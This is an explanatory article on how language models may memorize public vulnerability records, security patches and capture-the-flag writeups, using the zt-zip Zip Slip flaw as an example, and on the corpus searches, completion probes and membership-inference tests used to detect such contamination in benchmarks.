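# Memorization of public vulnerabilities, security patches and capture-the-flag solutions by language models

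## Public vulnerability records and how models learn them

Large language models can find, exploit and repair security flaws in software. Researchers measure these abilities using flaws with known answers, most of them taken from public records. Each of these public flaws was reported months or years ago and then fixed. The faulty code, the fix and usually a few explanations have been on the open web ever since, and AI companies collect training text there. When a model answers correctly, it may have worked out the answer from the code or reproduced it from its training data.

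The second possibility is called memorization, which means that specific training content is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in a form the model can reproduce or use. Contamination is exposure to test items or their answers that may distort a score, and score inflation is the part of the score that the model would not have earned without that exposure. The size of this inflation in security testing is disputed. Some experiments detect no inflation, while Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, found scores about 20 points lower on one company's private code than on public code. Tracing what is published about a single flaw over time helps explain how results can differ so much.

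### The public life of Zip Slip

The Java library zt-zip unpacks zip archives, which store a name for each file inside them. Its `process` method, in `ZipUtil.java`, once joined that name to the output directory and wrote the file there without checking the resulting path. An attacker could therefore name a file `../../tmp/evil.sh`. Each `../` moves up one directory, so the file is written outside the output directory, where it could overwrite a program that the machine will run later. This kind of flaw is called a path traversal. The security company Snyk found the zip version in many libraries and named it Zip Slip.

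According to Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, the company privately warned the makers of zt-zip on 18 April 2018. A list that Snyk keeps on GitHub shows that they fixed the problem in version 1.13, on 26 April. The fix is a short security patch, a code change that removes a vulnerability. Before writing anything, the method now checks whether the name contains two dots and whether the resolved path lies outside the output directory. If both are true, it stops with an error message that the file "is trying to leave the target output directory". Snyk told the public about the vulnerability on 5 June, so the fix was available for about forty days without a public explanation.

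The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018), came later still, on 25 July, ninety days after the fix. It is an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, which gives each entry its own number. The entry is short, with two sentences on the flaw, the affected versions, a few links (one of them to the patch) and the label CWE-22. This label is the number for path traversal in the Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of weakness types. The entry does not include a method name, but OSV, a database that repackages such entries for automated tools, does. OSV's *CVE-2018-1002201* (2018) gives the file name `ZipUtil.java` and the function name `process`. It lists three functions of that name, while Dozono and colleagues count one.

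More copies then appear on other sites. Ecosyste.ms' *Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory in zt-zip* reprints the advisory text and reports that 3,286 code repositories depend on the library. Snyk's account includes a vulnerable Java snippet and the contents of a malicious archive. Snyk's GitHub list includes dozens of other projects with much the same code, which Snyk attributes partly to developers sharing snippets on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site.

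Finally, vulnerability records end up in research datasets, where they do the most damage to testing. Li and Dutta's *CWE-Bench-Java* collects 120 Java vulnerabilities, along with a table of the file, class, method and line numbers that each patch changed. The table is effectively an answer key, and the dataset's front page shows one complete row as an example, for a flaw in the message broker ActiveMQ. Dozono and colleagues took the public half of their test, including Zip Slip, from this dataset.

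### How the record enters a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in code, `if` or a bracket may be one). The model reads the tokens in order, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and receives a small adjustment to its weights that makes the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels anything. The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the average negative log-likelihood:

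$$\text{NLL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 to the three tokens of a text, their negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, which average 1.80. This average tends to be low for text from the training data, but also for predictable text that the model was never trained on, such as the standard opening lines of a Java file. Every method built on the formula therefore has trouble telling the two apart.

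Outsiders mostly have to guess whether a given model was trained on the Zip Slip record, because the companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, consider it likely that this data includes public benchmarks and reproduced CVE examples, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Researchers can examine open corpora more closely. To build The Stack v2, one of the largest collections of training code, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) took only the latest version of each GitHub repository's main branch, as of September 2023 (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). For a flaw patched in 2018, the collection would therefore contain the patched method, and the vulnerable version could get in only through an outdated copy elsewhere.

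Deduplication makes this harder still. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped files whose five-token sequences overlapped by about 0.7 or more, and kept one file per group, preferably from the repository with more stars and forks (a fork is a copy of a repository under another owner). When a patch changes only a few lines of a long file, the old and new versions overlap far more than that. The unpatched file in an old fork of zt-zip and the repaired file in the original repository would therefore probably fall into one group, and only the repaired file would be kept.

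Yet a lot of vulnerable code remains after filtering. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) matched the files of this same corpus against the version history of nearly all public repositories. Of the 87 million files in the most strictly filtered edition, they found 19,944 that had a later version from a commit (a recorded change) mentioning a CVE number. The commits covered 6,947 different CVEs. The count may include harmless files changed in the same commit as a fix, and it misses the many fixes that mention no CVE. They attribute the vulnerable code mainly to developers who copy code into their own projects and never hear about the patch.

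The corpus also contains text that ties code to meaning, which plain source files rarely do. Lozhkov and colleagues added bug reports, Stack Overflow questions and pull requests, which are proposals to change a repository, complete with the discussion and the code before and after. For Zip Slip, the routes look roughly like this:

| Public record | What it gives away | Likely route into training data |
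|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable method | The flawed code, with nothing to mark it as flawed | Stale copies in other projects |
| Patched method | The repair, with nothing to mark it as one | Latest version of the repository |
| Pull request with a fix | Location and repair, tied to a description | Pull-request data, if the fix went through one |
| CVE entry and advisories | Library, versions, type of flaw | Web crawls |
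| OSV record | File and function name | Web crawls that include machine-readable files |
| Snyk's explanation | The general pattern and how to exploit it | Web crawls |
| Research dataset | File, class, method and lines | Copies on code and dataset sites |

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so it limits which vulnerability records the model could have memorized. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released that September. That is about eight years after the Zip Slip patch and its CVE entry came out. For newer flaws, the stated cutoff is a less reliable guide. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff can differ from the stated one, because web crawls contain many old copies of the same page and deduplication misses them. The study used Wikipedia, but the mechanism isn't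 specific to encyclopedias. A cutoff can also fall between the release of a patch and the publication of its CVE entry. Training data that ended in May 2018 could have included the zt-zip patch without any CVE entry to explain it.

### Four tasks and their scores

Detection is the most frequently measured task. Dozono and colleagues give the model the full vulnerable version of every file that the patch later changed and ask it to list the methods that need fixing. The answer counts as a hit if it includes at least one method that the developers changed. In other tests, the model classifies a single function as vulnerable or not. Some of these tests use vulnerable-patched pairs, which contain the same code before and after its patch.

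In reproduction, the model has to build an input that triggers the flaw, such as an archive that writes a file where it should not. In repair, the model writes the patch. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first examines a benchmark that gives a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) the vulnerable project, a crash report and an input that causes the crash. The patch passes if the crash no longer occurs. The remaining task is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a competition in which players break into a deliberately weak program or decode a message to recover a secret string, the flag. Many players later publish writeups, which are step-by-step solutions that often include the flag, and some developers deliberately train models on them.

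Reproduction, repair and CTF scores are usually plain success rates. Detection needs a finer measure, because a model that reports everything as vulnerable would never miss a flaw. Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right. Recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. The F1 score combines the two and punishes a low value in either:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

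Suppose a test has ten flaws and a model makes twelve reports, six of which are right, each for a different flaw. Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is about 0.55. If the model had also memorized the answers to two of the four flaws it missed, and made the same six mistakes, precision would be 8/14, recall would be 8/10, and F1 would rise by about 0.12, to 0.67.

### From exposure to a higher score

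Memory can produce those twelve points only if four things happen in sequence. The answer must have been in the model's training data (exposure), training must have left it in the weights (storage), the test prompt must bring it back (retrieval), and what comes back must help with the question (usefulness).

Exposure to a fix is hard to establish. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) points out that a repository's presence in a corpus does not show that the fixed file was there, since the patch may be newer than the snapshot. Even when a model has seen a fix, it often fails to store it, because it sees most documents only a few times and keeps the gist of far more than it can recite. *ASAD* (2026), a study of debugging agents, cites measurements in which newer models predicted a well-known set of Java bugs about as well as code they had not seen. It also argues that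 stored solutions should have let its agents fix nearly 100% of the bugs, while they fixed at most 32.5%. That rate rules out a model that memorized the whole benchmark, but not one that memorized a tenth of it.

Whether a model retrieves a memorized record depends on the cues in the prompt. The first line of the Zip Slip item in the test by Dozono and colleagues contains `org/zeroturnaround/zip/ZipUtil.java`, which is a very strong cue because almost the same string appears in the OSV record. The method alone, with its names changed, would be a much weaker cue.

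Usefulness is the step that gets the least attention. If a model's training data contained the function `process` in two unrelated files, one from an outdated copy of a library and the other from the repaired version, training would make both versions of the function more predictable to the model. But if neither file was labelled and no text connected them, the data did not show which version was dangerous. When asked whether one of them is vulnerable, the model may find both equally familiar and have to analyse the code. The familiarity could even hurt if the model treats well-known code as safe.

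Having seen the patched method in training is valuable when the task is repair. The method is the answer, whether or not it was labeled, and a model that simply continues the code in the most familiar way will write the missing check. The CVE entry gives the type of flaw but no line of the repair, so it helps with identifying the flaw rather than fixing it. It therefore makes little sense to call a model contaminated on a vulnerability without specifying the task.

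How much memorization helps a model also depends on how detailed the memory is. *RealVuln* (2026), a test of vulnerability scanners on 26 public Python repositories, includes 120 traps, pieces of safe code that look suspicious. They are based on the reasoning that remembering only that a file is vulnerable does not help a scanner avoid flagging the safe code in it. But a model that had memorized something like the OSV record, including the function name, could flag only that function, which would raise both its precision and its recall. *RustMizan* (2026) trained three models directly on its test items, and their scores rose by 47 to 72 points. It is unclear whether ordinary pretraining, where the answer is a few lines among trillions of tokens, also raises scores this way.

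### Remembering, looking up and knowing

A model can also reach a right answer by lookup, which means finding the published answer during the test. From the outside, this resembles memorization. An agent with web access can open the OSV record, and one without it may still find the patch in the project's version history if the testers forgot to remove it. Lookup doesn't require exposure in training, so testing on flaws from after the training cutoff doesn't protect against it. Cutting the network connection and removing the answer from the files does, but these measures have no effect on memorization.

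General security knowledge is harder to separate from memorization, because both come from training. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* gives the rule for safe extraction, which is to check that an entry's target path lies inside the destination directory before unpacking it. A model that has learned this rule can find the flaw in zt-zip even if it has never seen zt-zip before, and that is the skill the test is meant to measure. Asking about a different flaw in the same library can reveal whether the model has this skill. vuln.today's *Zt Zip* lists one in versions 1.18.0 and earlier, where an archive entry named `/` or `./` can change the access permissions of the output directory itself. A general distrust of archive contents still helps the model here, while a memorized association between zt-zip and path traversal does not and may mislead it.

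The boundary is still blurred, because a model may have learned the rule from Snyk's explanation, which also describes the zt-zip case, or from any of the dozens of other projects with the same mistake. Under the definition of score inflation, an answer is not inflated if the model would have found the flaw without the zt-zip records, whatever else it had read. In practice nobody can retrain a leading model without those records to check, so researchers look for traces of memorization instead. A repair that reproduces the original developers' error message word for word is much stronger evidence of memorization than one that only checks the path, which any competent programmer would write.

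## Finding known code in training data and model completions

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on a vulnerability is to search the training data for it. If that data is not public, researchers can use a completion probe, in which they give the model the beginning of a known text and check whether it continues the text exactly. Both methods are simple but have trouble with security patches, because a patch tends to change only a few lines of a long file.

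### Searching the corpus

The coarsest method is to check whether a repository is in the corpus at all. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos and colleagues did this for five collections of real bugs, using a public lookup tool for The Stack, an open code corpus. Version 2.0 contained 43% of the repositories behind GitBug-Java (a collection from 2023), 80% of those behind the much older Defects4J, and 92% of those behind SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems reported in popular Python projects.

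A match does not show whether the corpus includes the fix, so in *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) also check the project's public history. They look for each block of the patch in the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff. If the code has changed too much to tell, they insert the newer code into the buggy version and run the project's tests. If the tests pass, the newer code contains an equivalent repair. In six bug benchmarks, more than half of the patches were still in place. The method misses patches that were in the training data but had disappeared from the project by the cutoff. Wu, He and colleagues estimate that this affects about 10% of the samples.

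A finer search compares the text itself. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and developers often use 13-grams to keep test questions out of training data, since thirteen words rarely fall in the same order by chance. This method is poor at distinguishing a vulnerable function from its patched version, because the two usually share most of their 13-grams. Suppose a vulnerable function has 300 words and its patch inserts 20 more in one place. The vulnerable version contains 288 overlapping 13-grams (300 − 12). Only the 12 that span the insertion point are missing from the patched version, so the other 276, or 96%, occur in both. The patched version has 308, and 32 of them include at least one new word.

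A filter that reacts to a single match will therefore flag both versions if a corpus contains either one. This is harmless when the aim is to keep test material out, but it doesn't show whether a model saw the flaw, the fix or both. To tell them apart, one has to search only for the 32 sequences with new words, which appear in the fix, or the 12 that the patch broke up, which appear in the vulnerable version.

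In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) further trained open Qwen models on security text, most of which another model had generated from CVE entries, weakness catalogues and similar sources. They extracted about 467,000 distinct 13-grams from 27,201 pieces of benchmark text and dropped every training sample that contained any of them. This filter and their other checks removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples. Most of the removed samples were generated texts based on MITRE material and CVE entries, whose wording overlapped with test questions about the same identifiers. The percentage does not show how many test questions would otherwise have leaked. The filter could also remove a sample that matched only the benchmarks' standard instructions, because the comparison text included them.

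Before comparing text, the filter converts it to lower case and strips every character that is not a letter or a digit. This lets it match text despite differences in formatting, but in code the stripped characters can be the whole patch. For example, a common fix for reading one element past the end of an array changes `i <= n` to `i < n`, and after stripping, both versions become `i n`.

The filter does not catch paraphrases. For example, one advisory might read "an archive entry whose name contains `../` can write files outside the target directory", and another "by putting parent-directory sequences into a file name, attackers escape the extraction folder". Both describe the same flaw, but they share no two consecutive words. This matters for MiST because its training data includes about 234,000 deliberate paraphrases of its sources. Before generating any text, Ovadia and colleagues therefore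 removed the CVE entries that appear in two of the tests in CTI-Bench, a threat-intelligence benchmark, and the code whose fixing commit appears in the validation or test part of PrimeVul, a benchmark with pairs of vulnerable and patched code. They acknowledge that paraphrased leaks remain possible. Filtering the new data also cannot undo the effects of the Qwen models' original training.

### Asking a model to continue the code

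*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise definition for the completion probe. A string $s$ is extractable from a model $f$ with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains $s$ directly after some $k$-token string $p$, and $f$ outputs exactly $s$ when prompted with $p$ under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same answer.

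Carlini and colleagues took sequences of up to 500 tokens from the Pile, a public training corpus, and gave a model trained on it everything except the last 50 tokens. They counted a success only if the model produced those 50 exactly. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data, completed about 6% of the same sequences, mostly number series, repetitions and stock phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. The sample deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times in the corpus, so the 40% does not apply to the Pile as a whole. The 6% is what a model can guess without having read the text, and a completion rate means little without such a comparison. Code also has many conventional openings and closings that a model can guess this way.

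Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, applied the method to Python. They took 150-token passages from files with at least five copies on GitHub and kept 1,000 whose last 50 tokens the model CodeGen-2B-Mono could reproduce from the first 100. They then cut the prompt to 50 tokens and tested a range of models. The largest, with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the passages, and the smallest in the same family reproduced 10%. Because they had selected passages that were easy to extract, these results are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how much code a model memorizes overall. The largest model reproduced 93 of the 135 passages that were mostly data, such as long tables of values, but only 296 of the 679 that contained ordinary program logic, which is what most security patches consist of.

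In the Zip Slip case, the prompt has to stop just before the patch, because the two versions of `process` are the same until the new one checks the path. A model that recites an earlier part of `ZipUtil.java` has probably seen zt-zip, but the recited code doesn't show which version. If the model writes the file without checking the path, it may be recalling the old version or producing typical careless extraction code. Even a path check shows knowledge of this particular fix only if it repeats the developers' own details, such as their error message.

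Demanding 50 perfect tokens is strict, and many studies use a more forgiving score. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced n-gram accuracy, which starts the model at several points in a text and checks only the next few tokens each time. In the notation of *CodeMMLU* (2024), a benchmark of questions about code, the score for a dataset of $S$ texts with $K$ starting points each is:

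$$\text{n-gram accuracy} = \frac{1}{S K}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{K} I\left(\hat{X}^{(i)}_{start_j : start_j+n} = X^{(i)}_{start_j : start_j+n}\right)$$

Here $X$ is the actual text, $\hat{X}$ is the model's prediction, and $I$ is 1 if the two sequences of $n$ tokens match exactly and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 8 of 10 sequences exactly, the score is 0.8.

Averaging over a whole file brings back the problem with pairs. If a patch changes 40 tokens in a file of 2,000, a model that reproduces all the unchanged code and gets every changed line wrong still scores about 98%. The score then measures familiarity with the file and gives almost no evidence of whether the model has memorized the fix.

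### Five bug collections and nine models

Ramos and colleagues used the three measures together: repository membership, negative log-likelihood (the average surprise per token, where lower means more familiar) and n-gram accuracy with runs of five tokens. Their material was the fixed files from Defects4J (438 Java bugs), BugsInPy (493 in Python), BugsC++ (209), GitBug-Java (199) and SWE-bench Lite (300). For comparison, they drew 250 Java and 250 Python files from repositories of 2024 with at least 100 stars, after filtering out those that overlapped with older code. They tested nine open models, from Salesforce's codegen-multi, with a cutoff in 2022, to Meta's Llama 3.1. The results for those two were:

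| Source of the files | codegen-multi 6B, log-likelihood | codegen-multi 6B, 5-grams | Llama 3.1 70B, log-likelihood | Llama 3.1 70B, 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 0.15 | 82% | 0.53 | 51% |
| GitBug-Java | 0.58 | 55% | 0.67 | 45% |
| New Java repositories | 0.85 | 48% | 1.03 | 41% |
| BugsInPy | 0.38 | 66% | 0.65 | 47% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 0.38 | 65% | 0.63 | 46% |
| New Python repositories | 0.73 | 42% | 0.68 | 44% |
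| BugsC++ | 0.48 | 60% | 0.77 | 45% |

(Log-likelihoods are comparable only within a column, because the models split text into tokens differently.)

There is strong evidence that codegen-multi memorized code from Defects4J. Its 5-gram accuracy on Defects4J is 34 points higher than on new Java code. In one example, the model was given the first part of a method from the text-handling library Lang and reproduced the rest of the solution, including the comments. The output contains a check that skips empty entries, which would otherwise crash the next statement, so the model appears to have memorized the patch as well as the surrounding code.

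Ramos and colleagues conclude that newer models trained on more data, Llama 3.1 in particular, show only limited signs of memorization. The Python figures support this, since Llama's scores suggest barely more familiarity with BugsInPy than with new Python code. The Java figures support it less well. Llama's log-likelihood on GitBug-Java is only 1.27 times that on Defects4J, a small difference that they emphasize, but its log-likelihood on new Java repositories is nearly twice that on Defects4J, and its 5-gram accuracy there is 10 points lower. They point out that differences in the kind of code may explain some of this. They attribute Llama's lower familiarity to its larger training set, of 15 trillion tokens against 1 trillion for codegen-multi. Their regression doesn't settle the matter, because 5-gram accuracy across all the datasets rose slightly with both model size and training tokens,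 which could reflect more memorization or better prediction.

The study by Ramos and colleagues is only indirect evidence for security testing. It covers ordinary bugs, and its newest models date from 2024. All its models are base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. It leaves out closed models because outsiders usually cannot get the token probabilities needed. Ramos and colleagues also say a model that had read only the buggy files would score almost as well on the fixed ones.

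### Probes for closed models

Later probes need only a model's written answers. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed fixing, without showing them the code or a list of files. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 such problems, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file 76% of the time. On equally popular projects outside the benchmark, the best score was 53% according to the paper's text, though its chart shows slightly higher scores. The gap remained when the researchers excluded reports that mention a file path or an import.

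This is evidence of familiarity, but possibly with the projects rather than the specific problems. A programmer who knows Django, one of the projects in the benchmark, could often name the right file from a bug report without having seen the fix. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested the models on more recent reports from the same projects. Scores fell there too, which suggests that the models remembered some of the specific problems, although the newer reports could also be harder to match to a file.

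Another of their experiments deals better with code that is nearly the same before and after its patch. They removed the faulty function from its file, asked the model to write it again, and measured how many of the 5-grams in its answer $\hat{f}$ also occurred in the patched and in the buggy version:

$$\Delta_5 = \text{overlap}_5(\hat{f}, f_{\text{patched}}) - \text{overlap}_5(\hat{f}, f_{\text{buggy}})$$

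Text that both versions share cancels out, so the difference reflects only the few lines that the patch changed. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's models favored the patched version. On the newer reports, six of the eight models favored the buggy version, as expected if their training data included the old code but not the fix. The prompt included the bug report, which often hints at the repair, in both cases, so the report alone cannot explain the different results. Researchers could use the same subtraction on vulnerable-patched pairs without modification.

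Liang and colleagues also ran a plain completion probe, ending the prompt just before the lines that the patch changed. The models reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the tasks. Liang and colleagues give no such rate for unseen code, and a block can be a single line, so some of these matches may be good guesses.

More recent models show the same kind of recall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified problem piece by piece, and human experts checked the model's answers for correct details that the prompt had not yet included. Every model they tested produced such details in more than 65% of the problems, and parts of the actual patch or its tests in more than 18%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated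 version, in which GPT-5 had up to 15 attempts per problem to get another model to reproduce the solution. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced a fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the solutions while it wrote the prompts, so OpenAI had a separate model check that the prompts did not reveal them. The examples show recall for certain problems, but OpenAI does not report how common it was. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, no model produced a complete patch.

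A security version of this probe could use a CVE number instead of the problem's number. The tester would then have to distinguish recall of the CVE entry from recall of the code. A model that correctly answers "zt-zip, path traversal" has shown only that it remembers the entry, which contains no code.

Single recitations are weak evidence about a whole repository, so Wu and colleagues combine many small probes. They look for lines that occur more than once in the repository and end in a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from what precedes it. Then they count how often the model supplies that word. If a model that has never seen the repository gets each word right with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ hits in $n$ attempts is:

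$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With $P_0 = 0.1$, two hits in 20 attempts are unremarkable ($p \approx 0.61$), while six or more would occur by chance in only about one in 90 such sets of attempts ($p \approx 0.011$). The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but lines from the same project are never fully independent. Combined with the search for surviving patches, the method ranked a contaminated sample above a clean one about 90% of the time on three open models with known training data.

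Wu and colleagues then removed the samples they judged contaminated from two public leaderboards. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the top ten systems fell by more than a fifth. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which the researchers attribute to better generalization. Both results are hard to interpret because removing samples also changes the mix of tasks. Many of the remaining tasks are bugs whose fixes the projects later rewrote or deleted, and these may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization.

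### Why a failed completion proves little

A long, exact and unpredictable completion is good evidence that a model has memorized a text. A failed completion doesn't show that the text wasn't memorized, because the failure often depends on the prompt. When Carlini and colleagues gave their largest model 50 tokens of context, it completed 33% of the sequences, and with 450 tokens it completed 65%. For their Python test, Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose 1,000 passages that CodeGen-2B-Mono had reproduced from 100 tokens. With 50 tokens, the same model reproduced 30% of them. Wording can matter as much as length. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), GPT-2 produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

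Greedy decoding can also miss memorized code. For example, a model may be certain of every token in a memorized patch except one, where it gives the memorized token a probability of 0.4 and a different token 0.6. Greedy decoding will choose the wrong token every time. If the tester instead samples tokens according to the model's probabilities, the model will produce the patch in about 40% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in ten. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measures these probabilities directly and finds memorized passages that greedy decoding misses.

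A comparison of 5-grams can miss code that a model has recited correctly. When asked to continue a patched file from the web framework FastAPI, Llama 3.1 70B put a line break after an opening bracket where the original had none, so the 5-grams no longer matched even though the code was otherwise the same. Commercial products can also make memorization harder to detect by filtering output, as GitHub's Copilot does to block memorized code.

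Finally, a model can memorize the key facts about a vulnerability without being able to reproduce any code. For example, a model that has memorized the OSV record for Zip Slip could fail every completion probe on `ZipUtil.java` and still give the right answer in a detection test.

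## Membership inference: testing whether code is familiar

Training on a function can raise the probability that a model assigns to it without enabling the model to reproduce it. Membership inference is a statistical test for this weaker effect. It computes a score from the model's outputs and uses it to decide whether a given text was in the training data. Researchers call texts in the training data members and all other texts non-members.

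### Three scores for one line of code

Most of these tests need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text chosen by the tester. Take a line of C that returns an error when a length exceeds a maximum, `if (len > max) return -EINVAL;`. A large model under test and a smaller one might give its ten tokens these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Token | `if` | `(` | `len` | `>` | `max` | `)` | `return` | `-` | `EINVAL` | `;` |
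|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The simplest test uses the average negative log-likelihood, or loss. The tester chooses a threshold $\lambda$ and counts a text as a member if $\text{NLL}(x) < \lambda$. For the large model the average is 0.87, so with a threshold of 1.0 the line counts as a member. Many papers instead use perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the same average, so it ranks texts in the same order.

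The loss test can't tell memorized code from code that is easy to guess. Comparing the model $M$ with a reference model $R$ is meant to correct for this:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \text{NLL}_R(x) - \text{NLL}_M(x)$$

The small model's average is 1.13, so the score is 0.26. Nearly nine tenths of the difference comes from `len` and `max`, the two names that a programmer had to choose. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) uses a ratio of the two models' values for the same reason. Licence notices are easy for both models to predict, while less trivial memorized content is easier only for the large one. An ideal reference would be the same model trained without the text in question. In practice, the reference is usually a smaller model from the same family, which may well have been trained on the same text, so the test works only if the smaller model memorized less of it.

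Min-K% Prob ignores the easy tokens altogether. It takes the set $L_K(x)$ of the K% least likely tokens and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|L_K(x)|}\sum_{x_t \in L_K(x)} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With K = 20, the set contains two of the ten tokens, again `len` and `max`, and the large model's score is (−2.30 − 3.00)/2 = −2.65. The idea is that unfamiliar text nearly always contains a few surprising tokens, and memorized text doesn't. If the model had memorized the two names and gave each a probability of 0.6, the least likely tokens would be `if` and `>`. The Min-K% score would then rise by 1.50, from −2.65 to −1.15, while the loss would fall by only 0.43, from 0.87 to 0.44.

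### How well the tests work

Loosening the threshold catches more members (the true-positive rate) but also flags more non-members (the false-positive rate). The ROC curve plots one rate against the other at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve as a single number, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more familiar than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

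Suppose three members have losses of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1, and three non-members have losses of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. But a tester who wants no false positives must set the threshold at 0.7 or below, which identifies at most one of the three members. A claim that a model was trained on a particular patch needs a test with few false positives, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, often 5%.

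*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tried nine tests on eight code models. Its main comparison used 1,600 Python functions from two known training corpora and 1,600 from code published since 2024. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is completely open, and matched members and non-members much more closely. Both papers also tested the loss divided by the text's zlib-compressed size, and ReCaLL, which measures how the loss changes when the tester puts known non-members in front of the text.

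| Test | AUC on Python functions (Li) | True positives at 5% false positives (Li) | AUC on matched pretraining text (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.61 | 10.6% | 0.56 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 9.5% | 0.59 |
| Min-K% | 0.61 | 10.3% | 0.57 |
| Reference model | 0.58 | 14.0% | not tested |
| ReCaLL | 0.80 | 28.1% | 0.53 |

(Li and colleagues' Min-K% row uses K = 30, and they had reference models for only four of the eight code models.)

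Apart from ReCaLL, the tests do little better than guessing. Shi and colleagues' matched text includes web pages and academic papers as well as code. On code alone, the eight better methods averaged 0.59 for Python and 0.64 for Java. Training a classifier on labelled examples hardly helped. Across all types of text, the best classifier reached 0.68, the same as zlib, and it fell to 0.61 when the researchers tested it on a type of text it had not been trained on.

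These error rates are a serious problem when few of the test items are members. *VulKey* (2026), a study of automated vulnerability repair, looked up 435 test samples from the PrimeVul benchmark in the training data of the open model StarCoder and found that 13 overlapped. A loss test with the rates in the table would flag one or two of those 13, along with about 21 of the other 422, so roughly one flag in sixteen would be right. The lookup is far more informative. Its repair system fixed only two of the 13, so these overlaps can account for at most half a percentage point of its success rate. (The tool checks the input code, so it could miss a corpus that contained only the repair.)

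*Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* limits the share of contaminated items among those a filter keeps in the test set, so the filter does not have to be right about every item. With scores as weak as those above, a strict limit would probably leave very few items.

### Why code is hard to test

Much of any program is predictable to a model that has never seen it. In Python, `for` and a variable name are nearly always followed by `in`, so that token contributes nothing to the test. Min-K% is meant to avoid this problem by scoring only the least likely tokens, but Li and colleagues found that in code these are often names at the point where the program first declares them. Such names are hard to predict in members and non-members alike, so their probabilities barely differ between the two. How much a model can guess also depends on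 the language. Wu and colleagues' test asks a model to supply rare words from a repository. When they calibrated it, the assumed success rate on unseen code that worked best was about 8% for Python and 20% for Java.

Membership inference can work well on some kinds of text. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, Shi and colleagues' better methods reached an average AUC of 0.88. Repetition in the training data does not explain the difference from code, since some of the web text occurred more often and was still much harder to detect.

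Near-duplicates make it unclear what counts as a member. Wu and colleagues' test wrongly flagged some repositories created after the training data ended, and reused code caused 90.3% of these errors. One of these repositories contained standard scaffolding from the Java framework Spring, so the model had probably seen that code in older projects even though the repository itself was new. A test can also miss code whose logic was in the training data. When Li and colleagues renamed the variables in member functions, the AUC of Min-K% on one StarCoder2 model fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

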